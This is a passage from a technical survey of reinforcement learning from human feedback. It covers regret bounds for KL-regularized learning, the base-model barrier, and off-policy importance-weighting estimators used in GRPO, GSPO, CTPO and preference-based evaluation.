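Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the need for coverage by using optimism. In each round, their algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and samples from the best policy for the inflated reward. Its regret is at most of order

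$$\eta\, d_{\mathcal{R}} \log(NT/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the eluder dimension. The bonus is often hard to compute for a rich class of rewards, which makes it unappealing for a language model.

In October 2025, Wu, Yang and colleagues showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the learner can leave out the bonus. In greedy sampling, the learner fits a reward and samples from the best policy for that reward. This usually works poorly in bandit problems because the learner can settle on one action and never discover a better one. But for rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy gives every response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its reference probability. At $\eta = 1$, these factors are 0.37 and 2.7, so the learner continues to sample whatever the reference model would. The regret still grows only as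 $\log T$, with an extra factor exponential in $\eta$, and the bound still contains the eluder dimension. In simulations with six actions and $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling learned about as fast as optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret.

### When the penalty becomes too weak

In March 2026, Ji and colleagues worked out where the benefit of the penalty ends, for $K$ unrelated actions and no context. Ignoring some logarithmic factors, the regret of their optimistic algorithm is at most

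$$\eta K \log^2 T \;\text{ when } \eta \le \sqrt{T/K}, \qquad \sqrt{KT} \;\text{ when } \eta \ge \sqrt{T/K}$$

They also proved nearly matching lower bounds, so this switch is a property of the problem and not just of their algorithm. The faster rate begins after about $\eta^2 K$ rounds. InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 corresponds to $\eta = 50$, so with ten possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1, the faster rate would begin after about 25,000 rounds. With $10^{940}$ unrelated responses, it would never begin in practice.

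Greedy sampling has a similar limit. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, a paper from September 2026, proved the first logarithmic-type bound for it that does not involve the eluder dimension. The proof has three steps:

1. The loss in round $t$ is at most $\eta S_t$, where $S_t$ is the average squared error of the estimated reward. This average is taken over responses from a policy $\pi'_t$, the best policy for some reward between the estimate and the truth.
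2. The learner fits its reward to past data, so its total squared error under the earlier policies is small, at most $72\log(2NT^3/\delta)$. To apply this to $\pi'_t$, the proof compares the policies. Each one reweights the same reference model using rewards between 0 and 1, so $\pi'_t$ gives no response more than $e^{2\eta}$ times the probability that an earlier policy gave it. Averaging over the $t-1$ earlier rounds gives $S_t \le \frac{72e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\log(2NT^3/\delta)$.
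3. The sum of $1/(t-1)$ up to round $T$ is at most $1 + \log T$.

The regret is therefore at most of order

$$\eta\, e^{2\eta} \log T \,\log(NT/\delta)$$

The old data already covers any response the new policy is likely to generate, so the proof doesn't need to count how often the policy generates responses outside that data. The bound has the same order when the feedback consists of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

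The factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ is about 7.4 at $\eta = 1$, about 4.9 billion at $\eta = 10$ and about $10^{45}$ at $\eta = 50$. At $\eta = 10$, even without its constant, the bound exceeds the number of rounds $T$ until $T$ reaches several trillion. The optimistic bound is better once $e^{2\eta}\log T$ exceeds the eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues saw this reversal in a simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate rewards. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when $\eta$ was small or moderate, but optimism eventually did better as $\eta$ grew.

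A tighter proof could not remove all of this exponential dependence for online DPO, which trains on comparisons of its own fresh responses and has no exploration bonus. Foster and colleagues discuss a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, online DPO needs at least as many reward labels as the smaller of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ is $e^{\eta}$.

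### What low regret leaves out

All the logarithmic results measure regret on the penalized objective. Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with low penalized regret may not have low ordinary regret, because a strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the reference model.

In the example with a single winning response among $10^{940}$, greedy sampling has a good regret bound at $\eta = 1$, although nobody could find the winner. If the reference model chooses uniformly, the best penalized policy writes the winner with a probability of only about $2.7 \times 10^{-940}$, so a learner that never finds it has almost no regret. That policy writes the winner half the time only when $\eta$ reaches about 2,164, and by then $e^{2\eta}$ is about $10^{1880}$.

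The bounds also assume that the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal{R}$. Enlarging the class makes this more plausible but increases $\log N$. At the extreme, a class that allows every assignment of rewards of 0 or 1 to the $K$ responses has $2^K$ members. Its $\log N$ is proportional to $K$, so the bound again depends on the number of responses. The theory explains how a learner can benefit when responses share structure, but it can't establish that human preferences have the structure a given reward model assumes.

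The policy is also hard to compute. The algorithms sample from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\eta \hat R(x,y))/Z(x)$, and Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume that a "planning oracle" can supply this policy. Rejection sampling can approximate it by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with probability $\exp(\eta(\hat R - 1))$. This may take about $e^{\eta}$ attempts per accepted response, or about 22,000 at $\eta = 10$. Sampling token by token would avoid the rejections, but Foster and colleagues point out that the ideal policy may have no explicit token-by-token form even when the reference model does. The ideal policy's next-token probabilities depend on $V^*$, which is infeasible to compute.

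### What changes when tokens are actions

The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues also covers MDPs. For episodes of $H$ steps, its regret bound is of order

$$\eta\, H^2\, d_{\mathcal{F}} \log(N' T H/\delta), \qquad d_{\mathcal{F}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} d(\mathcal{F}_h)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the class of candidate Q-functions at step $h$, and $N'$ depends on the sizes of these classes and of the class of exploration bonuses. The bound grows as logarithmically in $T$ as the bandit bound, but it is much worse for long responses. $H^2$ is 40,000 for 200 tokens. If every step has the same eluder dimension, adding these up contributes another factor of 200, for a total of 8 million.

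The factor $H^2$ comes from the proof, which breaks up the loss by replacing the best policy with the learned policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most $\eta$ times the square of the summed errors from that step onwards. Bounding the square of a sum by a sum of squares introduces one factor of $H$, and adding up the $H$ replacements introduces the other.

This doesn't prove that token-level learning needs 8 million times as much data, because both results are upper bounds. Zhao and colleagues also leave the dependence on $H$ for future work. The MDP result also allows for random, unknown transitions. Foster and colleagues note that without them, the problem is statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit. A token-level learner could then run the bandit algorithm on complete responses and inherit its bound.

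The two bounds also rely on different assumptions. The bandit bound requires only that the learner's class contain the true reward function. The MDP bound requires the class at each step to contain the best Q-function and to be "Bellman complete", which means that if we take any candidate for the next step and compute the value it implies one step earlier, the result must belong to the earlier step's class. A simple reward for a complete response can lead to complicated values for partial responses, so $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{R}}$ may differ greatly.

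A learner that chooses tokens can do better if the reward has suitable structure. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, studies a learner that builds a sequence one token at a time to maximize a noisy reward. It assumes "diminishing distance with more commons", roughly that two sequences become closer in value as they share more tokens. Under this assumption, regret grows linearly with the maximum length and more slowly than $T$, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A reward given only for one exact string violates the assumption, because changing a single token can lose the entire reward.

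### The base model as a limit on search

Regret bounds count ratings but not the computation needed to decide what to rate. Foster and colleagues count both, in a framework where the learner can get rewards from people or a checker and can sample responses from a model. They study policies that reweight the reference model using a linear reward with $d$ features.

With active exploration, the number of reward labels doesn't have to depend on coverage. Exploratory Preference Optimization, which adds an exploration bonus to online DPO, needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ labels however poor the reference model is. But nobody has shown how to optimize its objective efficiently, even in this linear setting. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm in their framework must draw at least as many samples as the smaller of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. Exploration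 can therefore reduce the number of labels, but it still needs a reference model that sometimes writes good responses.

The SpannerSampling algorithm needs few labels and runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient. It draws extra samples from the reference model while generating responses, which narrows the search to plausible text. The paper that introduces it also proves that changing only the training objective, as Exploratory Preference Optimization does, can't achieve efficiency in both labels and computation.

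The token-level view can reduce the amount of exploration needed. Suppose the reference model gives each token of an ideal 200-token response a probability of 0.9. It then writes the whole response about once in 1.4 billion attempts, although no single token is hard to find. Foster and colleagues show that a learner that explores from partial responses can rely on the reference model's coverage of single tokens instead of complete responses. This result also assumes that the optimal Q-function is linear in known features.

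Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, find a similar gap for tasks with checkable answers. In their model, each prompt has exactly one correct response of length $H$, built from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. If the base model already writes it with probability $\alpha$, a variant of REINFORCE can raise that probability to $1-\epsilon$ using about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\epsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

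reward queries, up to logarithmic factors. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. When the base model does little better than chance, $\alpha$ is about $k^{-H}$, and the number of queries can grow exponentially with length. They call this the base model barrier, and they prove that in the worst case no other post-training algorithm can avoid it with rewards for complete responses.

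A process reward, which here indicates after each token whether the response is still correct, removes the barrier. The learner can reject a wrong opening at once, as in the argument by Zhong and colleagues for token rewards, so the worst-case number of queries grows as $kH$ instead of $k^H$. With 50,000 tokens and 200 positions, that is 10 million instead of $10^{940}$, ignoring other factors. The improvement requires this extra feedback, not just treating tokens as actions.

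The exponential barrier and the modest label counts of Foster and colleagues come from different assumptions about how much can be learned from a poor response. With a linear reward, a poor response still provides information about the weights that determine every other response's score, but when only one string is correct, a wrong answer provides almost no information about which string to try next.

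### A test with a known target

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the starting probability in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding a response only if it contained the exact string, with a penalty for length. In some runs, they first used supervised training to make the quotation more likely.

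| Model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after supervised training | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, after supervised training | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly, while Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed to learn it. The models differ in size and training as well as starting probability, so the two Qwen3-1.7B runs make a better comparison. Raising Qwen3-1.7B's starting probability from 0.48% to 14% was enough for it to succeed. Clay and colleagues call the run that started at 0.48% a complete failure, but it reached 10% and might have needed only more training.

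They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. With this denser reward, Qwen3-1.7B rose from the same 0.48% to nearly 50%. The reward still scored only the complete response, not individual tokens. A bandit learner can therefore get past the barrier if its reward distinguishes close attempts from distant ones.

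The second task was a single competition maths problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time before training. Training raised this to 10.2% when only the correct final answer was rewarded, and to 92.2% when the model received partial credit for five intermediate results. Qwen2-7B had learned the quotation from a slightly lower starting probability using the all-or-nothing reward, so there is no universal threshold above which such rewards work. The partial credit was also unusually good, because Clay and colleagues designed it for this one problem. Even so, when they first trained the model to avoid the correct solution, it learned to collect partial credit but never produced the right answer.

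Preference fine-tuning is closer to the runs with dense rewards, because a reward model gives every response a graded score. The learner can improve gradually from the responses it already generates if small changes towards a better response also raise the score.

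## Reusing responses from an older or different model

Generating responses takes time and rating them costs money, so developers would like to use each rated response more than once. But a reused response may come from a model other than the one in training. Developers then have to estimate how well a new model $\pi$ performs from responses that another model $\mu$ wrote, which researchers call the off-policy problem. It comes up even within a single training run, because developers usually split a large batch of responses into smaller ones and update the model after each. From the second update on, the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses.

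If a whole response is treated as one action, the learner can correct for the difference between the models by reweighting complete responses. This correction is right on average, but its noise becomes unmanageable as responses get longer.

### Three estimators from bandit research

The quantity to estimate is the new model's average reward, $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$. The log contains $n$ prompts $x_i$, responses $y_i$ written by $\mu$, and rewards $r_i$. A plain average of the rewards would estimate $V(\mu)$. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) multiplies each reward by its importance weight:

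$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The denominator of $w(x,y)$ is the propensity, the old model's probability of generating the response. It cancels in expectation, because $\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$. IPS is therefore unbiased if the propensities are correct and $\mu$ gives nonzero probability to every response that $\pi$ might generate.

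The self-normalized version divides by the total weight instead of $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards, at the cost of a small bias that vanishes as $n$ grows.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought a third estimator to contextual bandits. It starts from the predictions of a reward model $\hat r$ and uses the weights only to correct that model's errors:

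$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)}\,\hat r(x_i,y) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it needs only $\hat r$ or the weights to be right. If $\hat r$ is right, the errors in the last bracket average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction equals the average error of $\hat r$ on the new policy's responses.

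For example, suppose the old model answers the question about South Africa with "Jacob Zuma" 80% of the time and with Cyril Ramaphosa 20% of the time, and the new model reverses these numbers. The rewards are 0.2 and 1.2, so the new model's true value is 1.0. A logged Zuma answer has a weight of 0.25 and a Ramaphosa answer a weight of 4. The reward model is slightly wrong: it scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.0. The estimates from ten logged answers depend on how many of them name Ramaphosa:

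| Ramaphosa answers out of ten | IPS | Self-normalized | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

With three such answers, the IPS estimate is higher than any reward in the log. With 1,000 logged answers, the standard errors would be about 0.060, 0.013 and 0.010. The general formulas, for a single prompt, are:

| Estimator | Bias | Variance, times $n$ |
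|---|---|---|
| IPS | None if the propensities are right | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2r^2] - V^2$ |
| Self-normalized | Of order $1/n$ | About $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2(r-V)^2]$ |
| Doubly robust | None if the propensities or $\hat r$ are right | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2(r-\hat r)^2] - (V-\hat V_{\hat r})^2$ |

Here $\hat V_{\hat r}$ is the reward model's estimate of the new policy's value, and the last variance assumes correct propensities. If $\hat r$ is the same constant $b$ for every response, the doubly robust estimator subtracts $b$ from the rewards and adds it back afterwards. With $b = V$ it has the same large-sample variance as self-normalization, and the best choice of $b$ gives a variance at least as low. This fits the title of *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026), although the paper acknowledges that practitioners like self-normalization because it is effective and has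 no settings to tune.

### Propensity overfitting

An estimator that works for one fixed policy can fail when a learner searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), called one such failure "propensity overfitting".

Suppose each of 100 prompts has ten possible responses, the old model chose among them uniformly at random, and the log has one response per prompt. Every response earns a reward of 1, so all policies are equally good. But a policy that always repeats the logged responses gives each a weight of 10, so IPS estimates its value as 10. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes each reward −1, and a policy that never chooses a logged response then gets the highest estimate, 0. In both cases, the learner raises its estimate by changing the total weight, without finding a better response.

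This matters for preference data because comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward scale. A learner that maximizes IPS could therefore copy the logged responses or avoid them, depending on an arbitrary constant. In the example, every policy that gives the logged responses any probability has a self-normalized estimate of 1 before the subtraction and −1 after it. Swaminathan and Joachims built a learning algorithm on this estimator, and it consistently beat the conventional one on several multi-label classification tasks.

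Self-normalization doesn't remove every form of the problem. Suppose half the prompts are easy and their logged responses get a reward of 1, while the other half are hard and theirs get 0. A policy can stop giving probability to the logged responses to the hard prompts. Their weights then drop to zero and the estimate rises to 1, regardless of what the policy writes instead. A KL penalty helps by limiting how far the policy can change to raise the estimate this way.

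### The cost of weighting a whole response

All three variances contain the square of the weight. In a language model, the weight of a response is a product of token ratios:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much a ratio varies: the average of $r_t^2$ under the old model is $1 + \chi_t^2$. If the ratios at different positions are independent, as Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, assume for this calculation, the averages multiply:

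$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\chi_t^2\big)$$

A divergence of 0.01 is small, such as when the old model is split 50–50 between two tokens and the new model is split 55–45. If every token has this divergence, the second moment is $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ for 100 tokens and $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ for 1,000 tokens.

The effective sample size, roughly $n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, is the number of fresh responses that would be about as informative as the $n$ logged ones. A thousand logged responses of 100 tokens are equivalent to about 370 fresh ones. At 1,000 tokens, it takes about 21,000 logged responses to match a single fresh one. The second moment grows roughly as $e^{T\chi^2}$, so with a tenth of the divergence, responses can be ten times as long for the same effective sample size. A fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one token at most positions, so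 the average divergence may well be below 0.01, but the second moment still becomes large for responses of many thousands of tokens.

The weights also become very uneven. In the 55–45 example at 1,000 tokens, the average weight is 1, but a typical weight is about 0.007 and only about one in twenty exceeds 1. The IPS estimate would therefore be far too low on most logs and enormous on a few. A doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this problem. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that when the weights are nearly zero with high probability, the correction almost disappears and the estimate inherits the reward model's error.

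### Which parts of the response to correct

Training algorithms avoid the full product of token ratios by using only some of the ratios in each weight. Multiplying by a token's ratio makes the average what it would be if the new model had chosen that token, so each possible weight corresponds to a response written partly by the old model and partly by the new one. The last column is calculated for a divergence of 0.01 per token and a response of 1,000 tokens.

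| Weight on the update for token $t$ | Text before $t$ | Token $t$ | Text after $t$ | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old | Old | Old | 1 |
| Token ratio, $r_t$ | Old | New | Old | 1.01 |
| Prefix product, $r_1 \cdots r_t$ | New | New | Old | 2.7 at token 100, 21,000 at token 1,000 |
| Whole product, $r_1 \cdots r_T$ | New | New | New | 21,000 at every token |

PPO and GRPO use the token ratio. It has low variance but is biased because it leaves out how the new model would have changed the text before and after each token.

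Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, objected to this in July 2025. They called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" and argued that since the reward belongs to the whole response, the weight should too. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

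GSPO multiplies the response's advantage by $s(y)$ and clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. The Qwen team fine-tuned a 30B Qwen3 model on tasks with checkable answers, splitting each batch into four minibatches. With the same amount of computation, GSPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and on the coding benchmarks LiveCodeBench and CodeForces, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The team also used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

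GSPO's results are better than Zheng, Liu and colleagues' argument that a token ratio cannot correct anything because it relies on a single sample from each next-token distribution. One sample per text is enough to correct the choice of that token, because importance weights also average out across responses. The token ratio's real flaw is that it does not correct for the text before and after the token, and GSPO does not correct for that either. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the true weight is the product of these ratios, 7.2, but GSPO's weight is 1.02. With weights this close to 1, GSPO probably affects training mainly through which responses it leaves out. Its clipping range of about 0.9997 to 1.0004 allows the product for a 1,000-token response to lie between 0.74 and 1.49.

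GSPO also solved a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of the network's components, called experts. After one update, the 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts it chose for the same response, which made token ratios change sharply. GRPO needed a workaround called Routing Replay, which reuses the old choice of experts during the update. GSPO trained stably without it, since averaging reduces the effect of errors in individual ratios.

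### The token objective as an approximation

In December 2025, the Qwen team defended the token-level objective after all. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. When the $\delta_t$ are small,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

Replacing the product with the sum turns the gradient of the response-level objective into

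$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

which is REINFORCE with a token ratio. The token-level objective is thus a first-order approximation to the response-level one, and the two gradients are identical when the models are. With 100 tokens and $\delta_t = 0.002$, the product is 1.22 and the approximation 1.20. With $\delta_t = 0.02$, they are 7.2 and 3.0.

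Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact error. Moving from $\mu$ to $\pi$ changes the expected reward by $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\sum_t (r_t-1)]$, the token-level estimate, minus

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t} r_j\Big)\Big]$$

Each term multiplies the change at one token by the change in everything after it. The error is therefore negligible for small updates, but it grows with the length of the response.

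Zheng, Lin and colleagues identify two reasons why ratios drift away from 1. One is staleness, the updates made since the model wrote the response. The other is that developers generate text with one program and train with another, and rounding differences between them change the probabilities even when the model's parameters are the same. The token ratio is the product of the two effects:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

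where $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the old model as run by the generating program and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the same model as run by the training program.

They tested this on 4,096 maths problems with a 30B mixture-of-experts model, deliberately using lower numerical precision for generation than for training. When every update used fresh responses, plain REINFORCE with token ratios was the most stable and accurate method. Training collapsed quickly without the ratios, even though they corrected only for rounding here. Dividing the loss by response length kept training stable but lowered accuracy. When they split batches into two or four parts, training collapsed early unless they used both clipping and Routing Replay.

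These results support keeping the two models close. They don't settle the disagreement with the July paper, because the experiments did not include GSPO or the full product. Routing Replay made the two programs agree more closely but brought no benefit with fresh responses. The Qwen team's explanation is that replaying the old experts changes the policy being optimized, so training can approximate the wrong objective more accurately.

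### Leaving out whole responses

PPO-style clipping is meant to keep the new model close to the old one by limiting the ratio of each token's new probability to its old probability, but this ratio is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with two updates. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, well outside the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, but moves only about 1% of the probability. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, so PPO doesn't clip it. Their alternative limits the estimated divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and they report that it beat GRPO on AIME 2024 problems.

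Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, go further and discard the whole response if any of its tokens shows too large a divergence:

$$M(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \le \delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The remaining responses get the ordinary token-level update. The method checks individual tokens but makes one decision per response, on the grounds that one badly mismatched token makes the rest of the response an unreliable guide to the new model.

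Li and colleagues start their case for the method from older theory, which bounds the error of the token-level estimate by $T(T-1)\delta$. For 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, this is 1,677, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. With further assumptions about the total divergence, they reduce the bound to 4.1, which is about 400 times smaller but still larger than any possible improvement in reward. This bound also requires every text the old model might write to meet the threshold, in which case the method discards nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main bound no longer applies if some texts fail. They then recommend the method as a diagnostic, since a high rejection rate indicates that the models have drifted apart, and as a way to drop the noisiest updates.

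In experiments with Qwen3-8B on maths problems, training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with token ratios alone, but masking kept it stable. Masking on the average divergence also worked. Two looser thresholds, one for the maximum and one for the average, kept training stable only when used together. Long responses are more likely to be masked under a maximum threshold, because a single token over it removes the whole response. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, training would lose about 10% of 1,000-token responses and about 63% of 10,000-token ones.

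### Correcting only the text so far

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the prefix product,

$$\rho_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t} r_j$$

The ratios after token $t$ average exactly 1 given the text so far. If the advantage of token $t$ depends only on the text up to and including that token, the later ratios only add noise, so the prefix product gives an unbiased gradient with less variance than the whole product. Early tokens benefit most, since the prefix product for a token near the end includes nearly all the ratios. Because the spread of $\log \rho_t$ grows as $\sqrt{t}$, the CTPO algorithm widens its clipping limits at the same rate.

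They trained Qwen3 models to solve maths problems with the help of Python and averaged the accuracy over four competitions:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (token ratio) | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO (geometric mean) | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO (prefix product) | 51.4 | 58.8 |
| CTPO with fixed clipping limits | – | 55.7 |

With fixed limits, the larger model scored only 0.2 points higher than with GSPO, so most of its gain seems to come from the clipping rule, not the prefix product. The clipping rule's benefit came mainly from one competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 55.5 to 65.0.

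The proof also doesn't cover the algorithm as used. CTPO gives each token the advantage of the complete response, which depends on later text that the old model wrote, as the table of weights indicates. A token's credit therefore depends on how well the old model finished the response. Removing this bias requires either the product over the whole response or a good value function for the new model.

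All these methods target the response-level objective, and the bandit view gives the exact weight for it. That weight is too noisy for long responses, and the alternatives that work all use the response's division into tokens to approximate the product, shorten it, average it or check it for mismatches. The token-level view is therefore useful here even if tokens are not rewarded separately. However, the evidence comes from long responses to tasks with checkable answers. For a 60-token reply like those in the HH experiments, a divergence of 0.01 per token gives the weight a second moment of only 1.8, so weighting the whole response may still be practical.

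### Estimating from preference logs

Preference logs add a complication because they contain choices between responses instead of rewards. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formulation. The old model produces a ranked list $A$ of $K$ responses, and a person reorders it. The reward is 1 if the person's favorite is the response the model ranked first. The IPS estimate for a new model weights this reward by $\pi(A \mid x)/\mu(A \mid x)$, the list's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

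If the person's choice depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order, the estimator can reduce variance by using the probability of the set instead of the probability of the ordered list. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set. When the list contains every candidate, both models produce that set with certainty, so all weights are 1.

One test used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, with Phi-3 as the old model and new policies ranging from Phi-3 to Llama 3. Ordinary IPS was the least accurate method for every list length, and weighting sets was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses. For pairs, a reward model alone did well because most choices were close to 50–50. Each prompt had only seven candidate responses, and the models' probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1 over those seven. This makes the problem much easier than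 evaluating freely written text.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people would prefer the new model's response to the reference model's. Each record contains two responses from the reference model and a choice $Z$, which is 1 if the person preferred the first. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two responses, the IPS estimate averages $\tfrac12[w_1 Z + w_2(1-Z)]$. The doubly robust version uses a preference model $\hat g$, which predicts the probability that the first of two responses wins:

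$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\hat g(x,y,y_a) + \frac12\,(w_1 - w_2)\big(Z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

If people like the first response more than $\hat g$ predicted, and the new model favors it more than the second, the correction raises the estimate. The training method, DRPO, maximizes the corrected estimate minus a KL penalty.

The estimate converges to the truth if either $\hat g$ or the estimated reference model is right, and people's choices need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound on DRPO's shortfall contains the product of the two models' errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute 0.01. The corresponding bound for PPO contains the full error of the reward model, and the one for DPO contains the full error of the reference model. But all three are upper bounds, and the theory assumes that the weights are bounded by a constant, which could be extremely large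 for long responses. In practice, DRPO clips the weights, which reintroduces some bias.

Xu and colleagues checked the robustness claim on film reviews, where they knew the true preference rate, 68.1%. The error was small when at least one of the two models was right. When both were wrong, the error stayed high and barely fell beyond 800 records. On TL;DR summaries, DRPO beat PPO and DPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Its win rates against seven variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%. On HH dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry model won 57% of comparisons with PPO but only matched DPO. A more flexible preference model gave better results, so the choice of model still matters despite DRPO's robustness.

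Often the propensities are unavailable because the responses came from a commercial model or from several models. Xiang and colleagues avoid them entirely. Their method, OTROPE, published in September 2026, uses $n$ human-rated responses $z_i$ from the old model and $N$ unrated responses $\tilde z_j$ from the new one. An automatic judge $\hat g$ scores both groups, and the human ratings $g^*$ correct the judge:

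$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^*\big(g^*(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

The weights $w_i^*$ add up to 1 and come from optimal transport, which finds the way to move one collection of points onto another that covers the least total distance. Each point represents a prompt and its response as numbers, so a rated response gets a large weight if the new model often writes something similar.

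On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, they estimated how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo win. With a weighted combination of small models as the judge, the average errors were:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Unweighted correction of the judge | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

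IPS and the doubly robust method had to use weights estimated by a classifier, so the table doesn't show how well they would work with exact probabilities. The gains were less certain on a second dataset, RewardBench 2. There, OTROPE's error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.103, compared with 0.125 for the doubly robust method, but it varied by 0.077 between runs.

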